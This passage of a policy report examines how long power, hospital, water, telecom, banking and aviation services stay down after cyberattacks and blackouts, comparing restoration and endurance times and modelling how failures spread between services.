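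Utilities shorten the wait for replacement transformers by sharing spares. Under an Edison Electric Institute programme that began in 2006, members must keep a certain number of spare transformers and sell them to a member that loses its own in a terrorist attack. A company called Grid Assurance also stores spares for subscribers. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security tested a transformer designed for fast transport, moving it from St. Louis to Houston and switching it on in less than a week. With a suitable spare, a replacement can take days or weeks instead of years. But there are only enough spares for a limited number of losses, and a spare of the wrong voltage won't work.

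Losing transformers doesn't always cause a blackout. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility avoided a major outage by sending power around the site. Repairs took 27 days.

| Event | Main damage | Until power was back for nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Kyiv, 2016 | None lasting | About 75 minutes |
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | Control electronics | Up to 6 hours |
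| Italy, 2003 | None lasting | About 18 hours |
| Spain, 2025 | None lasting | About 18½ hours |
| Northeastern US, 2003 | Little | Up to 4 days in places |
| Louisiana, 2021 | Poles, wires and transformers | More than a week |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Most of the grid | About 11 months |

The two longest outages followed hurricanes. In both cases, crews came from elsewhere to help, and most of the broken equipment was poles and wires, which are much easier to obtain than large transformers.

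### Can a cyberattack cause lasting damage?

Cyberattacks can physically damage equipment, at least single machines. In a 2007 test called Aurora, the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its breakers so that it reconnected out of step with the grid. The Stuxnet malware later wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

Doing the same to many large transformers is much harder. An attacker would have to overload them long enough to overheat the insulation, while disabling the relays that would disconnect them and hiding the readings from operators. Relay settings and equipment differ between sites, so an attacker would have to redo much of the work at each one. In Aurora, the testers knew the machine and controlled its surroundings. Sandworm, one of the most experienced groups in the field, failed to disable the relays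 at a single substation in 2016. No known cyberattack has destroyed a large grid transformer.

Damage to control electronics is much more likely than damage to transformers. In two cases in Poland, attackers deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and would not restart. Utilities can reload or replace such devices far faster than they can replace transformers, but hundreds of identical failures could require more spares and trained technicians than are available. Until the devices were working again, crews would have to run the affected sites by hand, as they did in Ukraine.

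A disruption lasting days is also possible without permanent damage. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days without affecting the country's wider supply. The type of plant is unknown, as is how much of the shutdown was precautionary. An industrial security specialist told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain specialised devices or study their manuals before they could target them, and that AI now reduces this work. This weakens the protection provided by differences between sites, and those differences are the main reason to expect few destroyed transformers.

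### What exercises and studies of long blackouts found

North America's largest grid security exercise, GridEx, takes place every two years. In November 2023, more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations spent two days working out how to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack, according to *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* by NERC, which sets the continent's grid reliability standards. Senior managers and officials taking part recommended new ways to keep voice and data links working and rules for running energy markets through a long disruption, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. The Iberian restart 17 months later also had problems with voice and data links.

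More than 370 organisations joined the next GridEx exercise in November 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2025), and NERC published the lessons in March 2026. Participants don't cut anyone's power, so the exercise tests coordination but can't measure how many hours a restart would take.

In November 2018, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an exercise on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, in which engineers spent a week trying to black-start a small isolated grid while a red team attacked it. The attackers undid some of the engineers' progress. Spain's restart in 2025 also had setbacks, such as lines that tripped repeatedly and isolated sections of the grid that were hard to keep stable, but nobody caused them deliberately.

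Studies of blackouts lasting weeks rely on scenarios because no large industrial country has had one in modern times. NIAC's *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018) describes an outage "beyond modern experience" that could last weeks or months across several US states. Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, notes that NIAC admitted nobody understood well how long different services could run without electricity. In 2010, the German parliament's technology assessment office studied a two-week blackout across several German states. It expected most phones to fail within hours or a few days, and filling stations to stop almost at once because their pumps need electricity. In its scenario, Germany still had plenty of fuel in storage but struggled to get it to generators.

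During a long blackout, fuel deliveries and communications depend on each other. Drivers need to know which generators are running low, but the phone masts that would carry that information need fuel for their own generators. The Iberian blackout ended before this became a serious problem, so it is weak evidence about the second or third day of an outage.

Staff would wear out too. Matthews cites US government guidance from 2022 that a long response to a cyberattack could exhaust personnel. Staffing one control-room desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. Two people can cover it by working 12-hour shifts with no days off, but it takes more than four people working a normal 40-hour week. A grid operator can therefore about double its staffing for a few days by cancelling leave, but not for the months it would take to replace transformers.

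## Running hospitals, water and public services without computers

Engineers can restart an undamaged grid within a day, but until then hospitals, water plants and phone companies have to rely on their own supplies. After a cyberattack, they may have to work without computers for months, even though they have power.

### What endurance time is made of

Endurance depends on backup power, stocks, paper procedures, staff who can follow them, and a nearby provider that can take the overflow. For anything kept in a tank or a storeroom, the time until it runs out is

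$$E = \frac{S}{u - r}$$

where S is the stock, u the rate of use and r the rate at which people can still replenish it. Suppose a town's water tower holds two days' normal supply and the treatment plant has stopped. If residents halve their use, the water lasts four days. If staff can also run the pumps by hand for long enough to meet a third of normal demand, it lasts 2 / (1/2 − 1/3) = 12 days.

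A service that needs several supplies can operate only until one of them runs out. A hospital with four days of generator fuel and one day of water can operate for one day, unless a water tanker arrives.

Requirements for backup power vary a lot. A German standard requires 24 hours of emergency power in hospitals, while British guidance recommends storing fuel for 200 hours. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects them to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but a hospital can satisfy this by planning to evacuate. These plans also depend on the generators working. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, backup power failed at NYU Langone hospital in New York and staff had to evacuate more than 300 patients.

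Stocks rarely last longer than a few days. Design standards shared by Minnesota and nine other states recommend that a water system store at least one average day's use. Britain's blood service aims to hold about six days' supply. Paper procedures have no comparable target. They can in principle continue indefinitely, but they get harder to sustain as staff tire and records pile up.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

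On May 14, 2021, ransomware struck the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health care. The HSE switched off its whole network of more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 sites, including devices the attackers had not touched. Staff went back to pen and paper, mobile phones and fax machines, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE commissioned. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services.

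The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not start with the most urgent ones. It had restored about half of its applications after a month and 1,075 of 1,087 after 130 days. Six days after the attack, the criminals gave away the key that unlocked the files, and PwC thinks recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without it.

Radiotherapy was the treatment that could least be delayed. It stopped at all five public centres, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to take urgent patients. British guidelines say that interruptions should not lengthen a course of treatment for the fastest-growing cancers by more than two days, because the tumour grows back during the gap. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* describes the private sector's role as very important during and after the attack. A country without spare private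 machines would have had nowhere to send these patients.

Most other care continued, but slowly. Doctors could take new X-rays but could not look up old ones or share images between hospitals. Staff also lost the automatic prompts that remind them to record everything. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) reports that staff had to type in months of paper notes once the systems returned, and that some data were permanently lost. *A resilient workforce* concludes that the effort of staff made up for systems that lacked resilience, but took an enormous toll on people already dealing with the pandemic.

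Nobody has a reliable total for the appointments lost, because the HSE could not separate these cancellations from those due to Covid-19.

### Blood tests in London and medical bills in the United States

Synnovis runs the laboratories for several large hospitals in south-east London. After ransomware locked its systems on June 3, 2024, it could process only a small fraction of its usual blood tests. The two hospital groups it mainly served, King's College and Guy's and St Thomas', postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but surgeons could not operate safely without quick test results. Most services did not recover until the autumn.

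Because staff could not match blood to patients at normal speed, they used more type O, which is safe for most people. By late July the national stock of O-negative blood, which hospitals all over England relied on, had fallen to 1.6 days' supply, partly because of this extra use and partly because too few donors had come forward.

Britain's Health Service Journal reported about 170 cases of patient harm linked to the Synnovis attack, most of them minor. King's College Hospital confirmed in 2025 that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. The death is one of the few that a hospital has publicly connected to a cyberattack.

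The attack on Change Healthcare on February 21, 2024 disrupted billing. The company passes claims between American pharmacies, clinics, hospitals and insurers, and handles about 15 billion transactions a year. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom. Electronic prescribing was working again after about two weeks and most claims were moving by late April, but the company's main claims exchange was not fully restored until November.

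In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, the American Hospital Association found that 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, for example because insurers could not approve treatment in time. Small clinics were in more danger of running out of money. The JPMorgan Chase Institute found that the median small business in the United States holds enough cash for 27 days without income, and many clinics waited longer than that to be paid. UnitedHealth lent providers more than $8 billion, which kept many of them running. Loans can keep a clinic that is short of cash open for longer, but there was no similar remedy for the missing blood tests in London.

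### How soon an attack on a hospital harms patients

Nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on US hospitals from 2016 to 2021 affected patient care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. The figure comes from *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* by Neprash and colleagues, who found disruption in fewer than half of all attacks when they included clinics and other providers.

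Three of the same researchers later linked the attacks to records from Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to four in 100. Most hospital stays last only days, so the harm to these patients must have begun within days. The researchers estimated that attacks had killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in six years, though the estimate is imprecise because it rests on a small number of attacks.

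WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, infected dozens of English hospital groups in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found 13,500 cancelled appointments and 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals, but no increase in deaths. A researcher found a way to stop the program on the day it struck, so most of these hospitals were disrupted for no more than about a week.

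If only one hospital group is down, neighbouring hospitals can absorb its patients, but their own care suffers. When ransomware disabled a hospital group in San Diego for about four weeks in 2021, *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* measured the effect on two emergency departments nearby. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled, to 360.

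### Water utilities in July 2026

In the last week of July 2026, attackers struck controllers at water utilities in at least seven US states. These small industrial computers read sensors and switch pumps and valves. According to CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, the attackers changed passwords and network addresses, leaving operators unable to monitor or control their equipment. CISA later counted more than 100 systems targeted in July (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)).

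In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the well and the treatment plant. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that for a few hours the town had only the water in its tower. The tower usually holds enough for two days. Staff isolated the system, loaded a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026).

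Clayton County, Georgia, was less fortunate, although its utility is far larger and serves more than 250,000 people (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran*, 2026). A pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on July 27, and some homes had little or no water until about 4 a.m. The utility thinks an intruder may have caused the failure (Williams, *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*, 2026). It told customers to boil their water, because contaminated water can leak into pipes when the pressure drops, and lifted the advice a day later. The usual bacteria test takes about a day, so more engineering skill could not have made full recovery much faster.

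In Plymouth, Minnesota, a city of 80,000, the attackers reached controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Crews ran the towers and stations by hand, and residents noticed nothing.

All three utilities restored supply within hours, which is good evidence that recovery can be quick. However, the attackers only locked operators out. If they had damaged pumps or altered the dose of treatment chemicals without anyone noticing, the water in the tower might have run out or been unsafe to drink. Sabin reports that US officials warned in August of hackers using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. These cases are therefore closer to AI-enabled disruption than anything in the hospital record, although officials did not say that the July attackers had used the script.

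### Why small operators take so long to get back to normal

Small utilities brought the water back quickly but were slow to restore normal operation. A week after the attack, Braham's two public works employees were still running the plant by hand and had to go there to change the treatment (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026). Two people can do this for a few weeks if nothing else breaks and neither falls ill.

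On the same page, Braham's mayor says another employee or new security technology would strain the budget, which depends on state aid that has not grown. The city's small size explains much of the strain. If a specialist costs $80,000 a year, that is $47 per resident in Braham and $1 per resident in Plymouth.

A lack of money is a weaker explanation for delays when the repair is cheap. Alpena Township, Michigan, with about 9,100 residents, lost remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems on July 27, and its contractor had to reprogram controllers at several sites. According to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026), the township's older modems could not support firewalls. Replacing all 15 would have cost $14,495, or about $1.60 per resident, but a month after the attack the trustees postponed the decision. Algonac, another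 Michigan town, approved an $8,850 upgrade (Topping, 2026, *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems*). Small councils meet infrequently and may have nobody to tell them how urgent a new modem is.

Old equipment also makes intrusions more likely. Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech, whom Williams interviewed, found more than 7,000 industrial controllers open to the internet, many of them still using the manufacturer's password. His team warned the owners, 30% of whom took their controllers offline.

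About 81% of the 49,500 community water systems in the United States serve 3,300 people or fewer, so the federal requirement for emergency plans does not cover them (Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026)). Together they serve only 7% of customers, which limits the national harm. But water systems are generally not connected to each other, so a town whose plant fails usually cannot draw on the next town's supply. Larger utilities aren't reliably prepared either. Federal inspectors found basic violations at more than 70% of those they visited in the months after September 2023.

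Outside help is limited. EPA, the federal agency responsible for drinking water, says it directly eliminated 350 vulnerabilities at water systems in 2025 and that many remedies are free or cheap. In August 2026, 116 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, called for giving infrastructure operators advanced AI for defence. No hospital or water utility signed, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). The article quotes the security specialist Summer Craze Fowler asking who at a local water company would build the controls such models need.

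Local governments have the same shortages, but many of their services can wait. After a cyberattack in July 2025, the city of St. Paul, Minnesota, shut down its systems and had to check the devices of 3,500 employees. Residents could not pay water bills online the next month, but the emergency number kept working (CBS News' *St. Paul officials say city systems will start coming online*). Late housing payments are more serious because people can lose their homes. The London borough of Hackney, which pays housing benefit to thousands of tenants, suffered a ransomware attack in October 2020, and some of its services did not return to normal until 2022.

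### Ukraine's largest phone network, December 2023

On December 12, 2023, Russian hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million subscribers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. Kyivstar began restoring calls the next evening and had all its services back eight days after the attack.

Eight days is fast for rebuilding the core of a national network, and the masts were undamaged. But people's safety depends on phones, and during the outage air-raid warnings stopped working in parts of the country. Some card terminals and cash machines also lost their connections, and workers in Lviv had to switch off the street lights by hand.

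Ukraine's operators had agreed to carry each other's customers in emergencies, but this did not help Kyivstar's customers. Other networks had to check those customers' accounts with Kyivstar, whose account systems were down. Customers queued to buy SIM cards from other companies, whose networks then slowed. People who already had a second SIM card could reconnect within minutes.

### What automation changes

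Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI will gradually take over work now done by people in power, water, transport and communications, leaving them fewer chances to step in or reverse a mistake. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, creating a security problem they still have. They add that AI needs power, water and telecoms to run. A utility that replaces its operators with AI could therefore lose the AI in a blackout, when it would need operators.

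In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, for which they no longer get any practice. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add that AI systems can handle the kind of uncertainty they trained on but struggle with crises that go beyond it. They propose limiting how much AI may do alone, according to the risk in each sector.

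The counterargument is that automation prevents many failures and shortens others. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* describes systems that repair common faults themselves and call in people only for new ones. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* also expects AI to improve operations and cyber threat detection. A town with two public works employees would benefit from software that detects a stopped pump overnight.

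Both arguments can be correct about the same plant. Suppose a water plant with two days' supply in its tower has ten one-hour faults a year and, once a decade, a failure that staff take 30 hours to fix by hand. Its downtime averages 13 hours a year. Automation then cuts the small faults to one a year, but few people still know how the pumps work, and the big failure takes 72 hours to fix. Average downtime falls to 8.2 hours a year, but once a decade the town now runs out of water for 24 hours, which never happened before.

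Nobody has measured how much slower manual recovery becomes after automation, so the 72 hours is only an assumption. Utilities can get most of the benefit of automation and avoid much of the risk if they keep manual controls and practise using them. Braham and Plymouth could run their equipment by hand in July because it still had a manual mode and someone was there to use it. Easterly wants Congress to fund such controls, according to ASIS International. Manual controls would help a hospital less, because its main problem is missing information.

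### Where the gap is widest

The table subtracts endurance time from restoration time. Figures marked with an asterisk are weak, usually because nobody has measured when serious harm begins. The Patelco case is a ransomware attack on a Californian credit union with about half a million members.

| Service and case | Restoration time | Endurance time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, Braham, 2026 | 90 minutes | About 2 days | None |
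| Power for hospitals, Spain, 2025 | Up to 18½ hours | At least 24 hours, if generators work* | None* |
| Bank payments, euro area, 2025 | 8 to 10 hours | Until the close, which operators can delay | None to a few hours |
| Power for phone masts, Iberia, 2025 | Up to 18½ hours | 2 to 8 hours | About 10 to 16 hours |
| Mobile phones, Kyivstar, 2023 | 1 to 8 days | Hours* | Days* |
| Small bank, Patelco, 2024 | About 2 weeks | A few days* | More than a week* |
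| Medical claims, Change Healthcare, 2024 | 4 to 9 weeks for most* | About 4 weeks of cash* | Up to 5 weeks* |
| Blood tests, Synnovis, 2024 | Months | Hours for urgent tests* | Months* |
| Hospital systems, Ireland, 2021 | 1 month for half, 130 days for 99% | 2 days for some radiotherapy, days for other care* | 1 to 4 months* |

The gap is widest in hospitals and their laboratories. Even if the endurance figures are wrong by a factor of five, the Irish gap would still be weeks long. But a hospital working on paper still treats most of its patients, so a four-month gap does far less harm than closing the hospital for four months would.

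Small banks fall in between. Patelco's members could not use online banking for about two weeks, and people who live from one pay cheque to the next cannot easily wait that long. In July 2024, an attack on one Indian technology supplier cut nearly 300 small banks off from the national payment network, but they were back on it within about a day. Two cases are too few to tell how long small banks usually take to recover.

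The evidence on poorer countries is also thin. In 2022, a ransomware attack shut down Costa Rica's tax and customs systems for about two months, and Vanuatu's government worked largely without its network for about a month. Neither country recovered more slowly than Ireland. The clearer difference is in backup power. A 2023 report by the World Health Organization and its partners found that only half of the hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity even in normal times. Staff there may be better than Irish staff at working on paper, but they have less fuel, fewer spare machines and often no private hospital nearby to take urgent cases.

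## How a failure spreads from one service to others

London hospitals postponed thousands of appointments in 2024, and phone masts in Spain and Portugal stopped working in 2025, because services they relied on had failed. The hospitals' computers still worked and the masts were undamaged. When a service fails this way, its own engineers can do little to end the outage, because someone else has to make the repair.

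### The channels

A failure can reach an undamaged service through at least five channels, which have different remedies.

| Channel | Example | What can stop the spread |
|---|---|---|
| A missing input | Phone masts without power, Iberia, 2025 | Batteries, stocks or another source |
| A shared supplier | Nearly 300 small Indian banks, 2024 | A slower way to do the same work, since the other customers are down too |
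| Money not received | Bank of New York, 1985 | Central bank loans and a later closing time |
| Loss of confidence | Firms that grew reluctant to send each other securities, 1985 | Credible information about who is affected |
| People or vehicles in the wrong place | US flights, November 2026 | Spare crews and aircraft |

In 2024, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, divided the spread of an incident into operational contagion, financial contagion and loss of confidence. A member of the committee used the same division in a 2026 speech. Missing inputs and shared suppliers are forms of operational contagion, and money not received is financial contagion. People and vehicles in the wrong place have no obvious equivalent in finance, but they matter a great deal in transport.

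One failure can spread through several channels. If a bank's computers fail, it may miss a margin call even though it has the cash. The clearing house may then treat the bank as a defaulter, and the bank's customers may start withdrawing money. This is different from many organisations failing in the same week without one failure causing another.

### A model of services that depend on each other

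In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a set of industries that buy from one another. Haimes and Jiang later adapted his equations to calculate how a disruption spreads. Orsi and Santos (2009), in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*, explain the result, which economists call the inoperability input-output model:

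$$q = Aq + c$$

Here q lists the share of normal output that each service has lost, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (stopped). The list c contains only the direct losses, such as damage from an attack. A is a table of weights that show how strongly each service depends on the others. If telecoms depend on power with a weight of 0.6, they lose 0.6% of their output for every 1% that power loses.

Moving Aq to the left gives (I − A)q = c, where I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The solution is

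$$q = (I - A)^{-1}c$$

Suppose an attack directly stops 50% of a country's power supply. Telecoms depend on power with a weight of 0.6, and power depends on telecoms with a weight of 0.2, because control rooms need data links. Then

$$q_{\text{power}} = 0.5 + 0.2\,q_{\text{telecoms}}, \qquad q_{\text{telecoms}} = 0.6\,q_{\text{power}}$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a power loss of 0.5 / (1 − 0.12), or about 57%. Telecoms lose 0.6 times that, or about 34%.

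Following the damage round by round gives the same answer. The 50% power loss causes a 30% loss in telecoms, which causes a further 6% loss in power, which causes a further 3.6% loss in telecoms, and so on, with each round 12% as large as the one before. The feedback accounts for 7 of the 57 percentage points of lost power. If the grid operator had voice and data links that did not rely on public networks, as the experts who investigated the Iberian blackout recommended, the 0.2 would fall to zero and the losses would be 50% for power and 30% for telecoms.

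A second version of the model, by Lian and Haimes, adds recovery over time:

$$q(t+1) = q(t) + K\left[Aq(t) + c(t) - q(t)\right]$$

K contains a recovery rate for each service. In each period, a service closes that fraction of the gap between its current loss and the loss implied by its direct damage and its suppliers' condition. Suppose engineers remove the direct cause at once, and each hour power closes half of its gap and telecoms a quarter. After one hour, the power loss has fallen from 57% to 32%, but telecoms have not improved. After four hours, the remaining loss is 9% for power and 21% for telecoms. In the Iberian blackout, communications also often returned two hours after electricity.

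Orsi and Santos used the model to simulate a four-week flu pandemic in Virginia in which 15% of people fell ill. It took 91 days from the start of the pandemic, or 63 days after it ended, for every industry's loss to shrink to 1% of its peak. How long such losses last after a disruption ends depends heavily on the recovery rates in K, which nobody can observe before a disaster.

### What the model leaves out

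The weights are the weakest part because analysts usually take them from national accounts, which record how much industries buy from each other, and a cheap input can be indispensable. A phone company that spends 3% of its revenue on electricity still loses its whole network in a power cut once the batteries run out.

The model also leaves out batteries and other stored supplies. In the example, telecoms start losing service as soon as power does, whereas a real phone mast works normally until its backup power runs out and then stops. *Socio-Economic Impact of the Covid-19 Pandemic in the U.S* uses a cascade model that comes closer, in which industries compensate for a drop in inputs until it passes a threshold.

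The basic formula also has no upper limit. If power and telecoms each depended on the other with a weight of 0.9, the formula would turn a 50% direct loss into a loss of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or 263%, which is impossible.

When stocks run out, the inoperability model underestimates losses, but customers who find another supplier lose less than its weights predict. Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, adds that the model ignores most of the gains from a disaster, such as extra sales for a stricken firm's competitors. He concludes that it tends to overestimate the losses it does cover and is unsuitable for deciding which industries to protect first. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, view it more favorably, as a simple but potentially very relevant use of Leontief's standard model.

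*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2026) applied three versions of the input–output approach to three long US blackouts. It measured each outage in three ways, using households cut off, electricity not delivered and satellite images of night lights. The choice of measure could shift the estimated loss by as much as 53% of the average.

Sprintson and Oughton also cite a study by Anderson and colleagues of the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. Its upper estimate was $6.53 billion in losses over three days, of which $2.12 billion came directly from the loss of power. Other research they review found that such models can overestimate losses by up to 41%. Even if the 2003 total is 41% too high, the true loss would be about $4.6 billion, still more than twice the direct loss. The model is therefore reasonable evidence that a long blackout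 causes large indirect losses, but poor evidence of how many hours any particular service would be down.

### A simulated attack on a large bank

Payment records allow a more precise study of how a shortage of money spreads. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) started with every payment sent over Fedwire in 2018, about $2.8 trillion a day. To simulate an attack that stops a bank from paying, they removed all the payments that one of the five most active banks had sent on a given day. The bank could still receive money, because the Fed credits incoming payments even when the recipient's computers are down.

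Money therefore flows into the affected bank and stays there, the reverse of what happened at the Bank of New York in 1985. A central bank would have to lend mainly to other banks instead of to the affected one.

The economists recalculated how much money every other bank would have had at the Fed at the end of the day. They classed a bank as impaired if that balance was more than two standard deviations below its average over the previous 30 days, well outside its normal range. On average, an attack on one of the top five impaired only 6% of institutions, but these held 38% of the assets of all the banks not directly hit. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), the average share of the network impaired is 31%.

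The other scenarios in the working paper were mostly worse:

- On the worst day of the year for each large bank, the impact was 63% greater than on an average day.
- If the attack hit a technology supplier that several large and medium-sized banks shared, it impaired 60% of bank assets on average.
- On 23 of the year's 250 payment days, attackers could have impaired a top-five bank by stopping only small banks, those with under $10 billion in assets. They would have needed to stop 24 of them on average.
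- If the attack lasted five days, the shortage across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.

The economists also modeled banks that react by hoarding cash. In this scenario, a bank stopped paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceeded its incoming ones by more than they ever had in 2018. Hoarding made the total impairment only about 1% larger, but the hoarding banks withheld payments worth about three quarters of a day's US GDP. A company could therefore go unpaid even though the bank holding back its payment was healthy.

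An "impaired" bank has an unusually low balance but can often still pay, and banks together held about $2 trillion at the Fed in 2018. In the simulation, no bank borrows from the Fed or makes payments by telephone, and the payment day is not extended. The 38% is therefore best read as an estimate of how far a shortage would spread before anyone responded. The five-day figure shows how large the response might have to be. One trillion dollars was about a fifth of the Fed's balance sheet at the time.

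### A real attack on a supplier to banks

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) examines what happens when people do respond. The two Federal Reserve economists used confidential data on an attack that lasted several days and forced a technology supplier offline. They withhold the company's name, the dates and the exact length of the attack.

More than 50 banks and credit unions normally reached Fedwire through this supplier. Keeping a second supplier in reserve was too expensive, and the suppliers' systems did not work together. During the attack, the banks and credit unions had to enter payments on a website or read them out over the telephone, usually no more than three per call, and staff needed authorisation in advance. The share of these institutions that sent at least one payment fell from 93% on a normal day to 74% on the first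 day of the attack.

Kotidis and Schreft compared the change in payments from the supplier's customers and from non-customers to the same recipient on the same day. On the first day, customers sent 33% fewer payments, and their total value was 46% lower. By the last day, the drops had shrunk to 11% and 18%, partly because the supplier had reconnected some customers. Without those reconnections, the last day's disruption would have been nearly three times as large.

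The first-day drop had little effect on the payment system as a whole, because customers normally sent only 0.7% of the value on Fedwire. A 46% drop in their payments therefore disrupted 0.32% of the total. If they had found no other way to pay, the disruption would have been the full 0.7%. In the raw data, the total value that customers sent fell by 72% from the week before, which implies a disruption of about 0.5%.

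About 60% of the banks that received payments got some of their incoming money from the supplier's customers, 15% on average. These banks received roughly 10% less on the first day. Small banks with little money at the Fed became more likely to borrow from it. Many larger banks borrowed from other institutions, and the very largest drew on their own reserves.

During normal hours on the first day, these banks also paid less themselves, which could have carried the shortage a step further. The Fed kept Fedwire open late, and once Kotidis and Schreft counted the evening payments, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. They conclude that the extra hours helped to prevent wider contagion. But the estimated drop was of similar size with and without the evening payments, so the evidence that the later closing time helped is weaker than their conclusion suggests, and weaker than the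 evidence on borrowing.

The published article, Kotidis and Schreft (2025), reports that continuity plans cut the effect by more than half and that large banks coped better. This is the best evidence available that preparation limits spread, but the attack happened to hit a supplier whose customers sent only 0.7% of Fedwire's value. If they had sent 20%, the same 46% drop would have delayed about 9% of payments by value, or around $250 billion a day at 2018 volumes. The drop would probably have been larger too, because many more banks would have been trying to send payments by telephone.

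Larger failures of this kind are plausible. Chang, Dice and colleagues (2025) found in *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* that suppliers often have worse security weaknesses than the institutions they serve. In their scenarios, a catastrophic attack on a supplier costs up to about 60 times as much as a routine incident, mostly through interrupted business.

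### The US ground stop of November 13, 2026

In aviation, the effects of a short failure can last long after it is fixed. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, November 13, 2026, part of the communications network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, failed. According to EconoTimes, 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports became unstable, and the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators first suspected a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where a contractor was installing a new router.

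Airways' *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop; Duffy Cites Legacy Network Problems* reports that Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, blamed overloaded older switches and routers and said newer equipment had not failed in the same way. If the first suspicions are right, a fault at one or two remote sites spread through a shared network to most of the country's control centres. Engineers ended the disruption by reducing the load.

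The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. It counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, not all because of the stop. The aviation data company Cirium, which counts differently, had listed 8,267 of Friday's 26,284 scheduled departures as cancelled or not flown by 10:30 p.m. If departures were spread evenly over 18 hours, about 5,800 would have fallen within four hours. Cirium's count is about 40% higher than this estimate, but it includes flights that airlines had cancelled earlier for bad weather and other reasons.

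Flights outside the four hours were disrupted because airlines reuse aircraft and crews all day. A plane might be due to fly from Chicago to Denver at 4 p.m. and on to Seattle at 7 p.m. If it leaves Chicago after 8 p.m., its pilots reach their legal limit on working hours before it is ready to leave Denver. The next morning's first flight out of Seattle then has no plane, although nothing went wrong in Seattle. Duffy said that night that some aircraft would have to wait until Saturday because their crews were unavailable, and Cirium already listed 1,201 of Saturday's departures as cancelled or not flown.

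Passengers form a backlog too. If planes are normally 85% full and airlines cancel 31% of a day's flights, the backlog formula implies that finding everyone a seat takes nearly two days, or less if some people drive instead. The time of day also mattered, because the same failure at 2 a.m. would have stopped few passenger flights, and engineers might have fixed it before the morning rush.

### When lending and substitutes contain the damage

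The strongest evidence that a spreading failure can be contained comes from payments, where the missing input is money, which a central bank can create. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some banks could receive payments but not send them. The Fed made up for the money stuck in those banks by lending and buying government bonds, according to Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system*. Supplying money also worked in 1985 and in the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied. In all three cases the Fed could trust the records of what banks owed and owned.

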